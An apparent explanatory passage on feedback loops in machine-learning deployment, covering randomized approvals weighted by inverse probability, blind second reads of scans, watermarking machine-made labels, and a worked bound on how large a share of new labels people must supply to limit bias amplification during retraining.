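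Labelling a random sample is not enough if the model's output also determines which outcomes anyone observes. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It could approve a small proportion of them at random, log each applicant's chance of approval and weight the results by the inverse of that chance. A hospital should not withhold treatment at random, but it could have a second doctor read some scans without seeing the model's answer.

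Developers who retrain on new data also need to know which labels came from the model. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers watermarked machine translations for this reason. To keep total amplification below a chosen limit, their formula requires the human share of new labels to be at least δ divided by that limit. If a model adds 2 points of bias and developers will tolerate 5, people must supply at least 40% of the new labels. Developers should measure δ again after each retraining, because the new model may add more bias than the last.
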